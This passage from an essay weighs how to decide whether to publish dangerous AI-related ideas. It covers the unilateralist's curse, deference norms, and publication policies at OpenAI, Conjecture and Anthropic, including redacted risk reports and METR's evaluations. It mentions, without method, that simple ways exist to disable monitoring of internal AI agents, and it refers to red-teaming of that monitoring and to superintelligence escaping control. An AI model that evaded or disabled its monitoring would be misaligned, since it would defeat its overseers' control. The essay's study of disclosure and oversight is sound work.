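The posts also have some value for people who think superintelligence is impossible. Models had already broken into real computer systems that summer, and closer oversight of AI companies might prevent worse break-ins. A sceptic might also want to know that people are building something they believe could kill everyone, because regulators and investors would ordinarily worry about a company willing to take such a risk, even if its engineers had misjudged the odds.

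## Rules for deciding what to publish

Roko and Coxon each decided for themselves to post what they had written. Most people who write about AI can do the same, so a text that nearly everyone considers too dangerous may still appear because one person disagrees. Groups can agree on rules to prevent this, but strict rules also suppress texts that would have done good.

### The unilateralist's curse

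Suppose ten research groups independently think of the same harmful text, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one group publishes. With only one group, the chance would be 10 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that people who act on their own judgement go ahead too often, even when everybody wants only the common good, a problem it calls the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because they valued the item more highly than anybody else did.

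*Unilateralist's curse*, a short reference entry, suggests that people talk to others before acting, defer to them, or adopt a procedure for deciding as a group. The table shows how different voting rules would work in the example if each group also had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a useful text as harmful.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful text appears | Chance that a useful text does not |
|---|---|---|
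| Any group may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Eight of the ten must agree | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

If everyone must agree to publish a text, one overcautious gatekeeper can block something useful. Requiring six votes out of ten works well against both blocking useful texts and publishing harmful ones, but people who think the harm would be far worse than the loss of a useful text might prefer eight.

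These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same expert, they will be wrong together, and the harmful text has a 10 per cent chance of appearing under every rule. People who work on AI safety read many of the same books and forums, so a vote among them would help less than it does in the table.

Groups that do not know about each other cannot vote on whether to publish, but each can allow for the possibility that others exist. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who take account of their own fallibility largely avoid the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking a text is equally likely to be harmful or safe, then reads it and judges it safe. If the researcher is right nine times out of ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that the text is harmful. Learning that two equally reliable people had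 separately judged it harmful should raise that to 90 per cent. The fact that others have not published an idea is much weaker evidence of harm, because most of them never had the idea or were busy with something else.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent does more good than harm, and that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Coxon's posts may be an example of such good, since they probably would never have appeared if he had needed his employer's approval. The arithmetic of the curse assumes that everyone is trying to do good, and consulting people who benefit from silence may only add their bias to the decision.

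### What people with different credences owe each other

A vote helps when people are independently trying to answer the same question, but people with different credences in superintelligence can disagree about publishing without either side having made a mistake. In the earlier model of publication, it took only one believer to release the warning over the sceptics' objections, or one sceptic to release the training method that every believer thought dangerous.

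In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong proposed that safety researchers not pass on anything that would be dangerous if a colleague's view of AI risk were correct, even if they think that view is wrong. Researchers hold different views, and the most accurate one probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone who does not hold it. If researchers repeat whatever seems harmless to them, they will sometimes spread ideas that really are dangerous, or colleagues who fear those ideas will stop sharing them. People usually understand that a personal secret belongs to whoever confided it, but they may feel freer to reveal a secret that rests on a claim about the world, because they think they can judge the claim for themselves.

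Taken literally, this rule would let anyone silence everyone else. The contributor's example is a stranger who announces that nobody must ever talk about birds. The proposal therefore exempts people who already knew the idea or later discover it independently. In one version, someone who would have found the idea a week later has to keep quiet only for that week. Under the proposal, telling a colleague about a dangerous idea does not make the colleague more likely to spread it, so asking for advice becomes safer.

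Another user asked whether Bob could stop people from discussing Alice's research just by declaring it dangerous. He could not, because the rule only protects an idea that somebody learned from a person who thought it dangerous. The most alarmed researcher can therefore veto publication of what he has confided to others, but not of the whole field's work. This seems a fair condition for hearing his ideas. The exception for ideas that someone would have discovered anyway is hard to apply, because a hint can steer their research without their noticing. The rule also stops a sceptic who was told an idea and thinks it false from publishing a rebuttal, so other researchers may go on believing it.

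The rule does not apply when a sceptic has an idea of his own and a colleague asks him not to publish it. Suppose the sceptic expects publication to do 2 units of good, while the colleague expects it to do 100 units of harm. The sceptic should hold back if he thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that the colleague is right. By the same calculation, if the colleague predicted a million units of harm, a chance of about two in a million would be enough to justify silence, which is Pascal's mugging again. People who ask others for silence should therefore explain, at least privately, how the harm would happen and how long the silence needs to last.

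### Rules that organisations have used

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes rules for AI companies after reviewing how people in biology, nuclear technology and computer security handle dangerous information. The table compares its main proposal with three approaches that organisations have used.

| Approach | What it covers | Who decides | What happened |
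|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged release, 2019 | One language model, GPT-2 | OpenAI | Outsiders published a similar model before OpenAI had finished |
| Conjecture's internal policy, 2022 | Ideas that could hasten AGI | Project members and a coordinator | Readers predicted delays |
| Wasil and colleagues' review boards | Important papers, models and other disclosures | Company leaders, after hearing from safety, governance and security staff | A proposal only |
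| Anthropic's redacted risk reports, 2026 | Evidence about the dangers of its models | Anthropic, which shows evaluators more than it publishes | Evaluators drew some less reassuring conclusions from the private evidence |

In a staged release, a developer publishes increasingly powerful versions of a model over time. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent computer science graduates had published their own model of the same size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to release a copy, but after talking to OpenAI and other researchers he decided against it because he thought the field needed a habit of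 caution before somebody built something truly dangerous.

Consultation worked with Leahy, but one other team defeated the delay, consistent with the unilateralist's curse. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode cannot show whether a staged release would limit the damage from a more dangerous model.

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, which published its policy on dangerous ideas in 2022. The policy let only named individuals know about a secret project and only members of selected groups know about a private one. New projects that might conceivably make AI more capable were secret by default. Staff could make a private project public only if everybody working on it agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Anyone, including senior managers, who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job.

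Conjecture limited access because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody leaks one. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the figure falls to 21 per cent.

Readers of Conjecture's policy saw several problems. Everyone who joined a secret project gained a veto over making it less secret, so the projects with the most members would be the hardest to open up. One reader expected research to stall whenever the coordinator was too busy to approve sharing it. Another complained that the policy mostly explained how to handle dangerous ideas and left staff to work out which ideas were dangerous. A reader also asked for a report after six months on how the policy had worked, but realised that Conjecture might not be able to write one without leaking something.

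Wasil and colleagues wanted AI companies to set up boards with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would first read a paper's abstract and decide whether it needed a review. Wasil and colleagues expected a board to examine only three to ten major decisions in full, and suggested limiting each review to perhaps two weeks. The board could recommend publishing, not publishing, or publishing with some details removed. Each company would decide whether the recommendations were binding.

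A board like this helps with the mistakes of individual researchers but not with pressure from the company, because members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release their leaders wanted. The board also has no power over other companies. Wasil and colleagues point out that even if nine-tenths of developers are careful, the rest may be the most likely to release a dangerous model.

They also recommend that, before deciding whether to share a text, researchers fill in a questionnaire about its possible effects, such as whether it would intensify the race between companies. Checklists have reduced deaths in surgery, although they seem to work best where staff already take safety seriously. A researcher who has finished a paper and wants to publish it could easily fill in the form without much thought, so Wasil and colleagues suggest consulting the board before the research begins.

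### Redacted reports and outside evaluators

By 2026 Anthropic was showing outsiders some of the evidence it would not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators extensive access and lets them publish their conclusions. In October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

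Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic publicly acknowledges simple ways to disable the monitoring of its internal AI agents, but does not describe them. Anthropic wanted to keep the details out of search engines and training data, which the blogger thought reasonable. Anthropic also left caveats about six of ten security controls out of the public version without identifying the six, so readers cannot tell which controls to trust. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic redacted one incident completely and published criticism of that decision by its own model, Claude.

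Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, so the public could learn that the report had given too favourable an impression, though not exactly why.

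A public summary can also mislead without hiding anything dangerous. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

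Anthropic was stricter with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly states that, apart from the exceptions noted, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

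Because of these statements, readers can tell whether important evidence is missing, which people looking for unpublished AI scenarios usually cannot.

Anthropic's reason for redacting resembles MIRI's reason for secrecy in 2018, but Anthropic also profits from staying ahead of its competitors. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, warn that AI companies may have incentives to conceal or distort information about risks, and compare these companies with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Readers of a redacted document cannot tell whether the company withheld information to protect the public or to keep its commercial lead.

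Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists could help set safety standards, and they have less to gain from haste than a company's employees. They could also check the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. For example, METR explained the methods it used to investigate an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face but did not publish its prompts.

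Cotra wants competitors to see enough detail to copy each other's safety methods, while Anthropic fears that some details would help rivals build more powerful models. This conflict is smaller when a company describes how it monitors its agents than when it describes how those agents speed up its research. An evaluator could reasonably demand more openness about monitoring, as long as an agent could not learn from the description how to evade it.

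### Measures between silence and full publication

A writer can often make an argument without including the operational detail. This suits scenarios in which people misuse AI, because readers can understand that an attack is possible without learning how to carry it out. The drawback is that leaving out detail can make a claim harder to check, as happened when a disputed report of a new botulinum toxin omitted the genetic sequence.

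Omitting a detail before publication is safer than removing it afterwards. In 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists published the Smyth report, a general account of how they had built the atomic bomb. *Can knowledge hurt you* describes how the second public edition left out a few sentences about fission products that make further fission harder. Anyone who compared the two editions could see which sentences somebody had considered sensitive. LessWrong's deletion of Roko's post drew attention to it in the same way.

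Limited circulation works best for weaknesses that a few people can fix. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. METR had also received five passages missing from the public version of an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). Governments could also limit circulation. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share some kinds of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

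The benefits are smaller for new ideas about how AI might cause harm. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses sending them only to people who can act on them, but warns that independent researchers would lose access to the latest ideas. The people developing those ideas would also miss corrections from forum users. A researcher without good contacts may not know whom to tell. One forum post advised people in that position to keep their ideas to themselves, because there was no established private channel.

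Limited circulation also defeats the purpose of a warning meant for voters. If a text like Citrini's memo were circulated this way, its first readers would have an unfair advantage over other investors.

Delay makes sense when information becomes less dangerous with time. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first, then publishes after the maker has had a chance to fix it. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar delay for discoveries that make AI more capable. Researchers would write up a result and store it privately with a timestamp, then publish it once another team had reported something similar. If no other team did so within a set period, the researchers could publish anyway.

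The timestamp would prove that they had made the discovery earlier. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it later. But journals and newspapers might still give much of the credit to the team that published first, and somebody would have to judge whether two results were similar enough. Delay is less useful for a scenario about superintelligence, because nobody can repair the fault in a few months and waiting would mostly postpone the benefits of the warning.

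Authors who worry about self-fulfilling misalignment can mark a text for exclusion from training data, for example by including a unique string of characters that AI developers can search for. This takes almost no effort and people can still read the whole text, so it suits detailed accounts of how models might evade monitoring. The marker works only if developers look for it, and people who quote or summarise the text may leave it out. The Next Web reports that a mechanism for keeping data out of training repeatedly failed at Anthropic. Even if exclusion worked, it might achieve little, since Tice and colleagues improved their models much more by adding good examples than by filtering out bad ones.

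Forecasts and warnings are more useful when they state a probability and the conditions attached to it. Coxon's posts, for instance, lacked a probability. Suppose an author gives catastrophe a 30 per cent chance if AI takes over AI research by 2028. A reader who gives that condition only a 10 per cent chance can put the risk by this route at 3 per cent without accepting the author's view of how fast AI will advance. Journalists can still cause misunderstanding by quoting numbers without their conditions, but numbers make misunderstanding easier to correct.

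Guidance for journalists suits warnings that reach most people as headlines, like Coxon's. Davila Montenegro's advice to keep words such as "could" and to identify forecasts would have corrected some of the coverage. The best evidence that such guidance can work comes from reporting on suicide. After sensational coverage of suicides on the Vienna underground, Austrian experts gave journalists guidelines in 1987, and the number of suicides there fell sharply in the following months. Those guidelines aimed to prevent imitation, whereas guidance on AI would mostly have to prevent misunderstanding and needless fear, so the same success is far from certain.

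### The case for open discussion

Some people believe that open discussion of catastrophic risks does more to help people prepare than to help anyone cause harm. In an online debate, one participant argued that defenders need a complete list of the dangers, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. On this view, people should discuss possible dangers publicly but keep the technical details private. Discussion attracts money and lets experts in different fields compare risks. The participant also doubted that much AI alignment research would exist if nobody had discussed the problem publicly.

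An invented example shows when openness helps. Suppose there are 20 ways to cause a catastrophe and defenders have blocked 15 of them. An attacker knows three of the 20, chosen at random, so there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the three will work. If somebody publishes the whole list and defenders then block all 20, the chance falls to zero. If they block only 19, it rises to 100 per cent, because the attacker now knows the one that remains. Openness therefore reduces the risk only if defenders respond quickly and leave few gaps.

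Someone who worked on biological risks replied that private disclosure was usually better. Many criminals and terrorists are unsophisticated, so publishing might give them an idea that seems obvious to an expert but would never have occurred to them. The people who can reduce a particular biological risk are usually few and well known, so an author can get most of the benefit by telling them privately, and can still publish later if that fails.

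This reply is less convincing for scenarios in which a superintelligence escapes control, because the attacker is the AI itself, which would hardly need people to give it ideas. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* makes this argument about s-risks, scenarios of suffering on an enormous scale. It adds that people facing so much uncertainty should try many strategies, and concludes that openness has the higher expected value. A commenter thought these arguments had merit but saw plausible replies to them. The commenter could not tell whether more openness would help and recommended roughly the existing level of caution.

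If safety from superintelligence depends on an international agreement, too many people could help reduce the risk to tell them all privately. A public warning may attract some people to the technology, but people already discuss superintelligence so widely that one more general warning adds little to that danger. A new recipe for making a weapon with AI could greatly increase the danger from terrorists, and its author could tell the few people able to block it without publishing it.
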